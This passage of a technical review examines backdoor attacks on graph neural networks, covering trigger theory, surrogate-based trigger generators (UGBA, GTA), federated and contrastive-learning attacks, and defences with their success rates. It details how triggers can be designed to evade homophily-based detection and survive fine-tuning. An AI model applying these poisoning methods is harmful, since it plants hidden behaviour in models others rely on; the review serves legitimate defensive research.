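Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, analyse triggers of any kind, whether they change links or features. Their first lemma gives the change in a node's representation:

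$$\Delta h_v=\sum_u(\pi'_{vu}-\pi_{vu})\,x_u+\sum_u\pi'_{vu}\,\Delta x_u.$$

Here $\pi_{vu}$ is the weight of node $u$'s features in node $v$'s representation before the attack, and $\pi'_{vu}$ is the weight afterwards. The first sum is the effect of changed links, and the second is the effect of changed features. The lemma assumes no non-linear functions between layers. In the example, only the first sum matters. The trigger node's weight rises from zero to $1/(d+2)$, and every other weight falls from $1/(d+1)$ to $1/(d+2)$. The score rises by $(wa+m)/(d+2)$, and the prediction flips when this exceeds $m$, which is the same condition as before.

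The second lemma states that the change must point towards the target class:

$$\langle \mathbf w_{y_t}-\bar{\mathbf w}_v,\;\Delta h_v\rangle>0.$$

The brackets mean an inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. $\mathbf w_{y_t}$ holds the classifier's weights for the target class, and $\bar{\mathbf w}_v$ is the average of all the classes' weights, weighted by the model's current probabilities for the node. Pan and colleagues derive the condition as an approximation for small changes, but it is necessary for changes of any size because the cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier is convex in the representation.

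However, this condition is far from sufficient. A trigger node whose features are all zero satisfies it, because the node dilutes the evidence for the original class. With four neighbours and a margin of 1, adding this node only moves the score from −1 to −0.83, which doesn't change the prediction.

### Does every effective attack lower homophily?

From these lemmas, Pan and colleagues argue for a theorem about "feature-based homophily", the similarity between a node's features and the average features of its neighbours. According to the theorem, any effective attack makes this similarity lower, on average, for poisoned nodes than for clean ones. The proof measures similarity by the inner product and relies on four assumptions:

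- Clean nodes have an average homophily at least as high as that of the whole graph.
- The average features of a poisoned node's neighbours tend to point away from the target class.
- When an attacker changes features, any part of the change that does not push towards the target class does not raise homophily on average.
- When an attacker changes links, homophily falls.

The last assumption is the effect that the theorem is supposed to prove for attacks on links. The first is almost the same as the theorem, because if every node is either clean or poisoned, clean nodes can average at least as high as all nodes only if they average at least as high as poisoned ones. Pan and colleagues justify the third by arguing that an attacker has no incentive to raise homophily, but an attacker who wants to avoid detection does have one.

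The theorem fails without the third assumption. Suppose that a node and the average of its neighbours both have the features $(1,0)$, and that no clean node uses the second feature. If the attacker sets the node's second feature to $a$, the inner product with the neighbours' average is still 1, but a large enough weight on the second feature flips the prediction. Cosine similarity, which Pan and colleagues use in their measurements, would fall to 0.71 for $a=1$, but an attacker can compensate by also changing the node's other features. For example, if the neighbours average $(1,0,0)$, changing a node from $(1,1,0)$ to $(1,0,0.5)$ inserts a trigger in the third feature while raising the cosine similarity from 0.71 to 0.89.

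Attacks on links can avoid lowering homophily in a similar way. The attacker can give the trigger node a copy of the poisoned node's features, plus a value in the unused feature. If the poisoned node has four neighbours, and its features have an inner product of 0.5 with the neighbours' average features and 1 with its own, attaching the trigger node raises its homophily from 0.5 to 0.6.

Pan and colleagues tested GTA, UGBA, DPGBA and SPEAR on four datasets, and poisoned nodes had lower average homophily than clean ones in all sixteen cases. The gap varied greatly, even for a single attack. With SPEAR, clean nodes averaged 0.81 and poisoned nodes 0.09 on OGB-arxiv, but the averages on Flickr were 0.32 and 0.31. The study compared different nodes, not the same nodes before and after poisoning, so part of a gap could come from the attacker's choice of nodes. The results are good evidence about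 these four attacks, but a trigger designed to preserve homophily might well not produce such a gap.

### Many trigger nodes or a few strong ones

In the example, the attacker needs a large value of $kwa$, which means many trigger nodes, strong ones, or some of both. Yang, Tang and colleagues base their defence, PRAETORIAN, on a similar argument. They measure how much a trigger changes the model's scores for a node and divide this change into two parts. "External influence" is the sum of the changes that each trigger node would cause alone. "Internal correlation" is the remainder, which arises only when trigger nodes act together.

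Their premise is that a trigger with a high ASR must cause a total change of at least some detectable size $\Theta$. They correctly prove from this that one of the two parts must be at least $\Theta/2$, but the same is true of any such total divided into two parts. The premise is less secure, because the change only has to exceed a node's margin, which is small for a node that the model is already unsure about.

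Yang, Tang and colleagues also argue that spreading the influence over many weak trigger nodes necessarily strengthens the internal part. The theorem does not imply this, and the example contradicts it. Suppose a node has four neighbours and a margin of 1, and an attacker attaches three trigger nodes with $wa=2$. Each one alone would raise the score by 0.5, which is too little to flip the prediction. Together they raise it by 1.125, which is enough. The external part is therefore 1.5 and the internal part is −0.375, which is negative because the trigger nodes dilute one another in the average.

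If the external part is at least $\Theta/2$ and there are $k$ trigger nodes, at least one of them must have an individual effect of $\Theta/(2k)$ or more. A small trigger therefore needs a node with a strong effect, but a large trigger may not.

The defender does not know which nodes belong to a trigger, so the defence cannot calculate either part directly. Instead, it measures how much hiding a node's features changes the predictions for its neighbours, and how well a model can reconstruct those features from the node's surroundings. The second measure can expose a group of similar trigger nodes even if they have no joint effect on the prediction, so the defence may work better than the theorem alone implies.

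### A bound that depends on the number of neighbours

*Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* also finds that well-connected nodes are harder to flip. It gives an upper bound on the probability that a triggered node $v$ receives the target class:

$$P\le 2F\exp\left(-\frac{\deg(v)\,(1-\rho)^2\,\lVert\mu_{y_t}-\mu_{y_v}\rVert^2}{2FS^2}\right).$$

$F$ is the number of features, $S$ is the largest value a feature can take, and $\mu_{y_t}$ and $\mu_{y_v}$ are the average features of the target class and the node's own class. $\rho$ measures the trigger's importance, simplified in the proof to the share of the node's neighbours that are trigger nodes. The bound decreases with the number of neighbours and increases with the trigger's importance.

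The bound is uninformative in many realistic cases. Pubmed has 500 features. If the two class averages differed by a tenth of $S$ in every feature, a node would need nearly 1,400 neighbours before the bound fell below 100%, even with $\rho=0$, but the average Pubmed node has between four and five. The proof also assumes that features are independent, that all nodes have the same number of neighbours, and that the trigger nodes' features average out to those of the target class. The last assumption excludes triggers that use extreme or otherwise unused values, which are the easiest to learn.

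### What the linear example leaves out

Real triggers often overlap with clean data. Suppose that 50 poisoned nodes and 100 clean nodes from other classes share a pattern. A model that could use only this pattern would minimise its loss by giving the target class a probability of one third, so the backdoor would usually fail. Zhang and colleagues similarly explain why their results were weaker when the trigger was as dense as the clean graphs. Directions that clean data leaves completely unused may also be rare in large datasets. OGB-arxiv has more than a thousand nodes for every feature, so its clean nodes probably use every direction to some extent.

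Non-linear layers can make up for this by creating new features. For example, the unit $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1.5)$ outputs 0 if only one of the two features is 1, and 0.5 if both are. If clean nodes never have both, the unit responds only to the trigger, although each feature is common by itself. Xi and colleagues suggest that GNNs are expressive enough to memorise triggered graphs without losing accuracy on others. On the AIDS dataset, the ASR of their attack rose from 95.4% with one GCN layer to 99.1% with three. This is weak support, because one layer was nearly enough and the attacker also controlled the model's parameters.

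The analysis by Gosch and colleagues covers non-linear networks more directly. With a suitable loss, training an extremely wide GNN is equivalent to training a support vector machine, an older type of classifier whose score for a test node $t$ is

$$f(t)=\sum_i y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti},\qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le C.$$

In the two-class case, $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, $\alpha_i$ is the importance that training gives to node $i$, and $Q_{ti}$ measures how similarly the network responds to nodes $t$ and $i$. A trigger works by making test nodes similar to the poisoned ones. In the linear example, it adds $a^2/(d+2)^2$ to $Q_{ti}$ when both nodes have $d$ neighbours, and nothing when the test node is clean. The limit $C$ caps each poisoned node's contribution, so an attacker with a weak trigger needs more poisoned nodes. The equivalence is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and the analysis covers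 limited changes to features, but not added trigger nodes.

The example also doesn't show the loss of clean accuracy that many experiments find, because it holds the other weights fixed. In real training, a false label changes all the weights. Suppose a poisoned node has four neighbours, an ordinary feature averages 1 across the five nodes, and the trigger has a value of 1 on only one of them. The false label then has five times as much effect on the ordinary feature's weight as on the trigger's. Clean samples counteract the effect on the ordinary feature's weight but not on the trigger's, so with plenty of clean samples the model can still learn the trigger with little loss of accuracy. False labels cannot be the only cause of the loss, because *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* found that nearly all the clean-label attacks it tested also reduced clean accuracy.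 Xi and colleagues suggest that recognising a large trigger uses up some of the network's capacity for its main task.

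## What can an attacker gain by simulating or controlling training?

An attacker who only supplies data can't control the victim's training, but can simulate it by training a private model on the same data, then design triggers that work on that model. An attacker who trains the victim's model can also adapt the model to the trigger. Experiments show a large gain from simulating training, but it is much less clear how much more an attacker gains by controlling it.

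### Simulating the victim's training

UGBA's attacker has the whole training graph and its labels, but doesn't know the architecture of the victim's model and must finish before the victim starts training. Dai and colleagues let this attacker train a surrogate, a two-layer GCN, alongside the trigger generator:

1. Choose the poisoned nodes and give them the target label. This choice stays fixed.
2. Use the current generator to attach a trigger to each poisoned node, and train the surrogate on the poisoned graph for five steps.
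3. Hold the surrogate fixed, attach triggers to all the nodes, and adjust the generator by one step so that the surrogate assigns them to the target class with higher probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the process converges.
5. Attach the final triggers to the poisoned nodes, hand over the graph, and keep the generator for activating the backdoor.

Step 3 tests triggers on every node, although only the poisoned nodes have them in step 2. This favours triggers that also work on nodes outside the poisoned set, as they must after deployment.

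In symbols, the attacker repeats the first of these updates five times and then makes the second one once:

$$\theta_s\leftarrow\theta_s-\alpha_s\nabla_{\theta_s}\mathcal L_s(\theta_s,\theta_g),$$

$$\theta_g\leftarrow\theta_g-\alpha_g\nabla_{\theta_g}\big(\mathcal L_g(\bar\theta_s,\theta_g)+\beta\,\mathcal L_c(\theta_g)\big).$$

The surrogate and the generator have parameters $\theta_s$ and $\theta_g$ and learning rates $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_g$. $\mathcal L_s$ is the surrogate's loss on the labelled and poisoned nodes, $\mathcal L_g$ measures how far the triggers are from working on all nodes, and $\mathcal L_c$, which has weight $\beta$, penalizes links between dissimilar nodes. The bar over $\theta_s$ means that the second update treats the surrogate as a constant.

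An exact solution would require fully training a surrogate for every version of the generator. Dai and colleagues train for 200 epochs, which amounts to 1,000 surrogate steps if each epoch is one round of steps 2 and 3. Training a new surrogate for 200 steps before each generator update would take 40,000 steps.

### The first-order shortcut

Changing the generator affects $\mathcal L_g$ in two ways. It changes the triggers on the nodes being tested, and it changes what the surrogate learns from the poisoned nodes. The full gradient includes both effects:

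$$\frac{d\mathcal L_g}{d\theta_g}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L_g}{\partial\theta_g}+\left(\frac{\partial\theta_s}{\partial\theta_g}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial\mathcal L_g}{\partial\theta_s}.$$

Calculating the last term requires differentiating through the surrogate's training steps, which takes a lot of computation. UGBA leaves it out. The surrogate still adjusts to the new triggers in the next five training steps, but the generator's update doesn't account for that adjustment.

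A small example shows how treating the surrogate's weights as constant can mislead an attacker. Suppose a trigger node has two features, with values $a_1$ and $a_2$. Clean data hold the surrogate's weight on the first feature at 1. Clean nodes don't use the second feature, so its weight depends on the trigger, and training brings it to $0.8a_2$. The trigger then adds $a_1+0.8a_2^2$ to the score for the target class. When both values are 1, the score rises at a rate of 1 with $a_1$ and 1.6 with $a_2$, so the attacker should concentrate on the second feature. If the attacker holds the weights constant, the rates appear to be 1 and 0.8, and the first feature wrongly looks like the better choice.

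The shortcut therefore undervalues features that the model could learn from the poison. Repeating the loop can correct this. In the example, the second feature has the higher apparent rate once $a_2$ exceeds 1.25. Dai and colleagues do not compare the shortcut with the full gradient, but their results show that the shortcut is enough for a strong attack.

### How well do the triggers transfer?

The victim trains a new model from scratch, and its architecture may differ from that of the attacker's surrogate. Dai and colleagues tested a GCN, GraphSAGE and a graph attention network (GAT) as victim models. The table gives the average ASR over the three, without a defence. SBA-Gen uses a random trigger and no surrogate, while GTA and UGBA train their triggers against a GCN.

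| Dataset | Poisoned nodes | SBA-Gen | GTA | UGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 42.5% | 90.3% | 97.0% |
| Pubmed | 40 | 32.0% | 86.6% | 92.3% |
| Flickr | 80 | 0.0% | 88.6% | 97.4% |
| OGB-arxiv | 160 | 11.3% | 75.0% | 96.6% |

The GTA in this table is a data-only version of the attack by Dai and colleagues. The attacker uses GTA's generator to poison the graph, and the victim then trains a model on that graph. In the original attack, the attacker alters a model and gives it to the victim.

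SBA-Gen and GTA both choose nodes at random and have the same budget, so the 48 to 89 point gap between them comes from the triggers. Part of the gap may arise because GTA uses a different trigger for each node, but the attacker needs a surrogate to learn those triggers. On OGB-arxiv, UGBA's higher ASR came with a 1.4-point drop in clean accuracy, while GTA caused no drop.

The results for each victim model are less uniform than the averages:

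| Dataset | Attack | GCN | GraphSAGE | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | UGBA | 98.8% | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| Cora | GTA | 98.9% | 99.5% | 72.3% |
| Pubmed | UGBA | 96.3% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Pubmed | GTA | 92.8% | 92.7% | 91.2% |
| Flickr | UGBA | 96.9% | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Flickr | GTA | 99.9% | 99.7% | 66.2% |
| OGB-arxiv | UGBA | 98.8% | 91.0% | 100% |
| OGB-arxiv | GTA | 75.2% | 55.5% | 94.3% |

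UGBA transferred well in every case. Its ASR was higher on the GAT than on the GCN for three of the four datasets, although the surrogate was a GCN. But all three architectures combine the features of neighbouring nodes, so the results may not carry over to a very different model.

On Cora and Flickr, GTA did at least as well as UGBA against the GCN and GraphSAGE. UGBA has the higher average only because GTA was unreliable on the GAT, where its ASR had a standard deviation of 28 points on Cora and 35 on Flickr over five runs. Some of those runs must have gone badly, and an attacker who contributes data can't know in advance whether the victim's run will be one of them.

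The Pubmed figures in the two tables don't agree. The three results for UGBA average 97.4% in one table, but the other gives 92.3%. For GTA, the corresponding figures are 92.2% and 86.6%. Dai and colleagues don't explain the difference, but UGBA is five to six points ahead of GTA in both tables.

They also compared UGBA with TDGIA and AGIA, two evasion attacks that attach new nodes at test time without affecting training. They tested the attacks on three models with some protection against manipulated graphs. On Flickr and OGB-arxiv, the evasion attacks had ASRs between 42% and 79%, while UGBA had ASRs between 94% and 99.9%. Influence over the training data probably explains only part of this gap, because UGBA also makes its trigger nodes similar to their neighbours, and some of these protections discount links between dissimilar nodes.

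### Simulation with less information

Other attackers simulate training with only part of the data. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* gives the example of a model trained on Twitter data, much of which is public and easy to collect. Dong and colleagues similarly assume that the attacker has a sample of the training data but doesn't know the model's architecture.

In *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, the attacker doesn't know whether the victim will use ordinary supervised training or another method, such as adapting a pretrained model with a prompt. The attacker simulates the victim with a fixed encoder that produces representations and a surrogate classifier that takes them as input.

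*HeteroHBA* (2025) applies a loop like UGBA's to graphs with several types of node. The attacker trains the surrogate on the poisoned graph, then holds it fixed while improving the generator. The generator selects both the trigger's features and the existing nodes it connects to, and an extra term in the generator's loss encourages varied triggers.

### Training the model and handing it over

The attacker in the original GTA, by Xi and colleagues, changes a pretrained GNN's parameters from $\theta_o$ to $\theta$ and releases the altered model for a user to fine-tune with their own classifier.

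Because the attacker doesn't know the classifier, GTA's losses compare representations instead of predicted labels:

$$\ell_{atk}(\theta,g_t)=\mathbb E_{G\in\mathcal D[\setminus y_t],\;G'\in\mathcal D[y_t]}\;\mathrm{dist}\big(f_\theta(m(G;g_t)),\,f_\theta(G')\big),$$

$$\ell_{ret}(\theta,g_t)=\mathbb E_{G\in\mathcal D}\;\mathrm{dist}\big(f_\theta(G),\,f_{\theta_o}(G)\big).$$

The set $\mathcal D[y_t]$ contains the attacker's graphs from the target class, and $\mathcal D[\setminus y_t]$ contains those from other classes. $\mathbb E$ is an average, and $\mathrm{dist}$ is the distance between two representations. The attack loss $\ell_{atk}$ is small when graphs with triggers have nearly the same representation as real members of the target class. A classifier that labels the real members correctly will then probably assign the triggered graphs to that class too. The retention loss $\ell_{ret}$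 is small when the altered model represents clean graphs as the original does.

GTA combines the losses in a two-level problem. The attacker looks for the trigger with the lowest attack loss, given that the model's parameters minimise the retention loss for that trigger. As in UGBA, the attacker alternates between updating the model and updating the trigger generator. But GTA's generator update also looks one training step ahead:

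$$\nabla_\omega\,\ell_{atk}\big(\theta-\xi\nabla_\theta\ell_{ret}(\theta,g_t),\;g_t\big).$$

Here $\omega$ denotes the generator's parameters and $\xi$ is the size of the simulated update. The expression evaluates the trigger on the model after one more simulated update, so it can include part of the indirect effect that UGBA ignores.

Over many small updates, the model can drift from one fully trained on the current trigger. In GTA, the attacker therefore periodically replaces the model with a fully trained one. UGBA has no such step, and its surrogate keeps building on what it learned from earlier triggers.

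Before releasing the model, the attacker may also fine-tune the original pretraining task's classifier on the pretraining data so that it fits the altered representations. Without this step, the classifier may be less accurate, and a user who checked the model's advertised accuracy could notice the drop.

### A gap in the published loss

As printed, $\ell_{ret}$ is the only loss that updates the model, but it contains no graphs with triggers, so this can't be the whole procedure. The loss is already zero when $\theta=\theta_o$, so an attacker who started from the original parameters would have no reason to change them. The look-ahead step would also achieve nothing, because a loss that doesn't depend on the trigger can't be used to predict how the model will respond to it. The generator would only be searching for triggers that deceive the clean model, which is an evasion attack.

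In their conference slides, Xi and colleagues give some of the missing details. They say the attacker inserts triggers into graphs from outside the target class and trains the GNN on the poisoned set, but they describe $\ell_{ret}$ only as the "loss of GNNs".

*GraphBackdoor*, the code that Xi and colleagues released, starts with a model trained on clean data and by default selects 10% of the training graphs. It gives these graphs triggers and the target label. Each training cycle updates the link generator, then the feature generator, and finally the GNN, which is trained on the triggered and clean graphs together. The printed formula is therefore most likely missing a term for the triggered graphs.

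The code is a simplified version, so it doesn't show exactly how the published results were produced. According to its documentation, it compares labels instead of representations and puts the trigger in a fixed region instead of searching for a suitable one. It also has no look-ahead step.

### Is GTA data poisoning?

The survey by Yang and colleagues classifies GTA as data poisoning, and *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* (2022) also describes it as graph poisoning. These labels fairly describe how the model learns the trigger, but they are misleading about the access the attacker needs. GTA's attacker poisons their own copy of the data, trains a model on it, and delivers that model. Someone who can only contribute data could not carry out the attack in this form.

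The survey's table of attackers' capabilities adds to the confusion. It lists GTA's attacker as controlling the samples and the loss but not the model, although the purpose of the attack is to alter the model's parameters. It lists UGBA's attacker as controlling all three, although that attacker can influence the victim's model only through the data. The survey describes UGBA as training "both trigger generator and GNN", so this entry may come from mistaking the surrogate for the victim's model.

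### Does the backdoor survive fine-tuning?

After the user's fine-tuning, GTA's ASR was between 96.4% and 100% on six graph-classification tasks, and 69.1% and 89.7% on two node-classification tasks:

| Pretraining data | User's task | ASR | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Fingerprint | 100% | 0.9 points |
| WinMal | WinMal | 100% | 0.0 points |
| Toxicant | AIDS | 98.0% | 1.4 points |
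| AIDS | Toxicant | 99.8% | 0.4 points |
| ChEMBL | AIDS | 99.0% | 1.2 points |
| ChEMBL | Toxicant | 96.4% | 0.1 points |
| Bitcoin | Bitcoin | 89.7% | 0.9 points |
| Facebook | Facebook | 69.1% | 2.4 points |

For the two rows with ChEMBL, a large collection of molecules, Xi and colleagues used publicly available GNNs. The backdoor worked about as well in these as in the models they pretrained themselves.

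The linear example, in which the trigger has its own feature, suggests why fine-tuning didn't remove the backdoor. A user's clean graphs contain no triggers, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to one. Weight decay could weaken the response, but only slowly.

Xi and colleagues also tried three classifiers that are not neural networks. The ASR was 99.5% with naive Bayes, 94.0% with gradient boosting and 90.1% with a random forest, and clean accuracy fell by less than one point in each case. These results support the idea of attacking the representation, since the altered GNN doesn't depend on one particular classifier.

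### What control adds to access

A trainer can make a few poisoned samples count for more. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025), a paper on defences, writes the loss for backdoor training as

$$\text{average loss on clean data}+\lambda\cdot\text{average loss on poisoned data}.$$

If the victim trains in the ordinary way, every sample has equal weight, so $\lambda=\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. At a poisoning rate of 5%, $\lambda$ is about 0.05. A contributor can raise it only by poisoning more data, but a trainer can set it directly. By default, *GraphBackdoor* gives the 10% of graphs that have triggers the same total weight as the other 90%, so each poisoned graph has nine times the weight of a clean one.

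An attacker who controls training could turn a failed attack into a successful one. In the linear example, with 99 neighbours and a trigger value of 10, the attack needed a poisoning rate above 10.1% to overcome weight decay. The attacker could poison 5% of the samples and weight them as if they made up 50%. They could also switch off weight decay, raise the learning rate or train for longer.

An attacker who controls the loss can also pursue objectives that a contributor can't express through data and labels. GTA's attack loss penalizes differences between two representations. A contributor's labels can only specify predictions, so the representations may match as a side effect, but the contributor can't require it.

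An attacker who trains the model doesn't have to rely on transfer, because the generator and the final model are trained together. The attacker can also measure the ASR before handing over the model and discard it if the backdoor failed. *GraphBackdoor* includes a similar check, which ends a round of training early if the model assigns every triggered test graph to the target class. When an attack's results vary as much as GTA's did on the GAT, a second attempt could do much better.

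Finally, the victim may never see the poisoned data. Yang, Tang and colleagues designed PRAETORIAN for a defender who has the poisoned graph and trains the model, but someone who downloads a finished model cannot inspect the triggers or the false labels.

Unlike a contributor, the trainer risks having the user reject the model after testing it, or fine-tune it in ways that weaken the backdoor. A contributor's triggers are in the victim's training data, so the model can relearn them each time the victim retrains.

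### How large is the difference?

No published experiment seems to isolate the benefit of controlling training. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* compares what attackers in different papers may know and change, but does not measure how much each kind of access improves the attack.

The results for the two versions of GTA don't show whether controlling training helps an attacker, because the experiments differ in several other ways. Xi and colleagues' version had ASRs of 69.1% and 89.7% on node classification, while Dai and colleagues' data-only version averaged between 75.0% and 90.3%. The datasets and victim models were different, and the first version had to survive fine-tuning. Xi and colleagues also counted every unlabelled node within reach of the trigger, while Dai and colleagues counted only the node with the trigger attached. A fair test would use one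 dataset, one generator and one poisoning budget, and vary only who trains the model.

Such a test might find little difference in ASR where data-only attacks already work well. UGBA reached at least 91.0% against every undefended model, so an attacker who also controls training could gain at most nine points. Control over training should matter more when the poisoning budget is very small, the trigger is weak, or the victim would otherwise inspect the data.

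## How does the attack change with federated, self-supervised or pretrained models?

The survey by Yang and colleagues defines the attack for a single trainer with one fully labelled dataset. Many GNNs are trained differently. Several parties may jointly train a model without sharing their data, an encoder may learn from an unlabelled graph, and a user may adapt someone else's pretrained model with a few labelled examples. Each arrangement changes where the attacker can insert poisoned data, and some have no labels to falsify.

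| Way of training | Where the poison enters | What ties the trigger to the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | The attacker's own training graphs | False labels on those graphs |
| Contrastive learning | The unlabelled graph or the finished encoder | Real members of the target class |
| Pretraining for later reuse | The encoder, or only the test input | Chosen points among the encoder's representations |
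| Prompt tuning | The prompt that the attacker publishes | False labels on the attacker's samples |

### Federated learning: one attacker or several

In each round of federated learning, the participants train the server's current model on their own graphs, and the server averages the parameters they send back:

$$\bar\theta^{(r+1)}=\frac{\theta_1^{(r)}+\theta_2^{(r)}+\dots+\theta_n^{(r)}}{n}.$$

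In round $r$, the $n$ participants return parameters $\theta_1^{(r)}$ to $\theta_n^{(r)}$, and their average is the starting point for the next round. Averaging reduces the effect of one participant's poison. In the linear example, where the trigger has a feature of its own, one attacker among five participants adds only a fifth as much to the trigger's weight per round as it would without averaging. But that feature is absent from the honest participants' data, so without weight decay they return its weight unchanged, and the attacker's additions accumulate.

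*Unveiling the Threat* (Xu, Koffas and Picek, 2024) compares two ways of organising the attack. In the centralised version, one participant puts the whole trigger into its graphs. In the distributed version, several participants each insert a different part, and the attacker combines the parts to activate the backdoor. The main tests had five participants, two or three of them malicious in the distributed version. Each part was a random pattern with about a fifth as many nodes as an average graph, and each malicious participant poisoned 20% of its graphs.

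The distributed attack had an ASR higher than or similar to the centralised one in almost every test. On the NCI1 molecules with a graph attention network, its ASR was about 18 points higher with two attackers and 21 points higher with three. However, it also poisoned more graphs. If the participants hold equal amounts of data, one attacker poisons 4% of all the graphs, two poison 8% and three poison 12%. Xu and colleagues cite the extra poison to explain why the distributed attack sometimes reduces clean accuracy more. A comparison with a fixed total number of poisoned graphs would show whether splitting the trigger itself helps.

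The results also differ from earlier ones on images, where a centralised backdoor worked much less well with part of the trigger than with the whole. On graphs, a single part often worked about as well as the whole. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model learns an image trigger as one pattern because its parts lie a few pixels apart, but learns each part of a graph trigger separately because the parts land on random nodes. In the distributed attack, the combined trigger worked at least as well as the individual parts, although it never appeared in training. This fits the linear example, in which each attacker must make its own part strong enough to flip a prediction alone, and the effects add up when the parts are combined.

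Trigger size mattered more than the amount of poisoned data. On TRIANGLES, a synthetic dataset with ten classes, enlarging each part of the trigger from 15% to 30% of the average number of nodes per graph raised the distributed attack's ASR from 9%, about the level of chance, to 80%. Such triggers are hard to hide, since even at the default size, three parts together can cover 60% of an average graph.

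Three defences built for federated learning performed poorly. FoolsGold reduces the influence of participants whose updates resemble one another, since attackers with a common goal may send similar updates. A lone attacker's updates differ from the others, so FoolsGold gave them more weight. On TRIANGLES with GraphSAGE, the centralised attack's ASR rose by about 20 points and clean accuracy fell by more than 20. Robust Learning Rate, which adjusts each parameter's update according to whether participants agree on its direction, reduced accuracy on two two-class datasets to about 50%, no better than guessing. FLAME, which combines filtering with added noise, nearly eliminated the backdoor on TRIANGLES for two of the three architectures, but lowered the ASR by only about 10 points on the molecule and protein data.

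The experiments by Xu and colleagues cover only graph classification. *Bkd-FedGNN* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark, extends the attack to node classification and tests 13 factors on 13 datasets. Some factors concern the federation, such as how the data are distributed among participants, how much their data overlap, how many participants are malicious and when they attack. Others are the trigger's size, type and position, and the poisoning rate. The benchmark includes 1,725 configurations and more than 8,000 tests.

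### Learned triggers and a certified defence

Random triggers are as inefficient in federated learning as elsewhere. *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each attacker a trigger generator. The attack, Opt-GDBA, scores every node's importance from its links and features, places the trigger on the highest-scoring nodes, and then chooses the trigger's links and features. The generator also takes the attacker's participant number as an input, so different attackers produce different triggers. In every round, each attacker trains its local model on the poisoned graphs and then improves the generator against that model.

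The main experiments had 40 participants (20 for MUTAG), a fifth of them malicious, and each attacker poisoned half of its graphs. These are the success rates with four-node triggers:

| Dataset | Same random trigger for all attackers | Different random triggers | Opt-GDBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BITCOIN | 57% | 63% | 99% |
| MUTAG | 48% | 52% | 85% |
| PROTEINS | 33% | 51% | 90% |
| DD (proteins) | 33% | 40% | 78% |
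| COLLAB | 37% | 54% | 84% |
| RDT-M5K (Reddit) | 40% | 57% | 89% |

Clean accuracy stayed within three points of the clean model's. The low attack success rates in the table are weak evidence of a backdoor, because Yang, Li and colleagues put triggers into all the test graphs, apparently including those already in the target class. A model with no backdoor could therefore score a third or more on a two-class dataset.

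Different random triggers again beat a shared one, by 4 to 18 points. This comparison equalises the total number of trigger links across all attackers rather than each attacker's poisoning rate, but the distributed version may still have had more poisoned graphs. The different triggers have four links each and the shared one has six, so the distributed version needs 1.5 times as many attackers to match the total.

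The gain from the generator is much clearer. On BITCOIN, replacing the learned location with a random one lowered the success rate from 99% to 81%, replacing the learned pattern lowered it to 77%, and replacing both lowered it to 63%.

Yang, Li and colleagues also propose a defence that works on a finished model. A hash function, which turns each node's number into a fixed but arbitrary value, sorts the nodes' features and the links of a test graph into $T$ groups. Each group forms a subgraph, the model classifies all $T$ of them, and the majority wins. Since every link and every node's features belong to exactly one group, a trigger that changes $m$ of them can change at most $m$ votes. The answer is therefore certain to stay the same if

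$$m\le\left\lfloor\frac{T_y-T_z+\mathbb 1[y<z]-1}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where $T_y$ and $T_z$ are the votes for the winning class $y$ and the runner-up $z$, and the indicator accounts for ties, which go to the class with the lower number. If 25 of 30 subgraphs vote for class 0 and five for class 1, the limit is 10. That is just enough for a complete four-node trigger, which changes up to four nodes' features and six links.

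The guarantee holds for any trigger within the limit, but it depends on the model classifying fragments of graphs correctly, which it often cannot do. On BITCOIN, where ordinary accuracy was 73%, the defence guaranteed a correct answer against changes of size 13 for 44% of test graphs with 30 groups and 58% with 50. The gap between ordinary and guaranteed accuracy was also large on MUTAG and PROTEINS. Also training the model on fragments narrowed the gap on sparse datasets but widened it on dense ones.

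The defence kept the target class from winning the vote in any of the graphs tested with Opt-GDBA's triggers. Yang, Li and colleagues call this a "certified backdoor accuracy" of zero. This result covers only those graphs and does not guarantee that a different trigger above the size limit would fail.

### Contrastive learning: no label to falsify

Contrastive learning trains an encoder, the part of a GNN that produces representations, without labels. The trainer makes two altered views of the graph, for instance by deleting random links. The encoder should then represent each node similarly in both views and differently from other nodes. A common loss for node $i$ is

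$$L_i=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_i^1,u_i^2)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_i^1,u_i^2)/\tau}+\sum_{k\ne i}e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_i^1,u_k^2)/\tau}}.$$

Here $u_i^1$ and $u_i^2$ are the node's representations in the two views, $\mathrm{sim}$ is a similarity measure, and $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. Labels are used only later, when a user trains a small classifier on the finished representations.

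*Graph Contrastive Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes three attacks on this process, together called GCBA. In all three, the trigger is a single node that the attacker links to the target node.

In the poisoning attack, the attacker links the trigger node only to members of the target class and then shares the graph. Training then associates the trigger with that class, because the trainer randomly deletes links to make two views of the graph. If each view loses 30% of links at random, a link to the trigger node survives in both views 49% of the time, in exactly one 42% of the time, and in neither 9% of the time. When it survives in only one, the loss pulls the representation of a node with the trigger towards that of a real member of the target class without it. In supervised training, a false label creates the same association.

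This argument is incomplete, because an encoder could also make the two representations match by ignoring the trigger, which would leave no backdoor. Training favors using the trigger more when the link survives in both views, because both views then share the trigger. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that both situations contribute to the attack.

The attacker changes no labels but must still know which nodes belong to the target class. Good trigger features matter as well, since earlier attacks on images had much less success with contrastive than with supervised learning when they simply added triggers to the target class. GCBA optimises the features on a surrogate encoder. Where features must be 0 or 1, it learns which ones to flip:

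$$\delta=\delta_0+(1-2\delta_0)\odot p.$$

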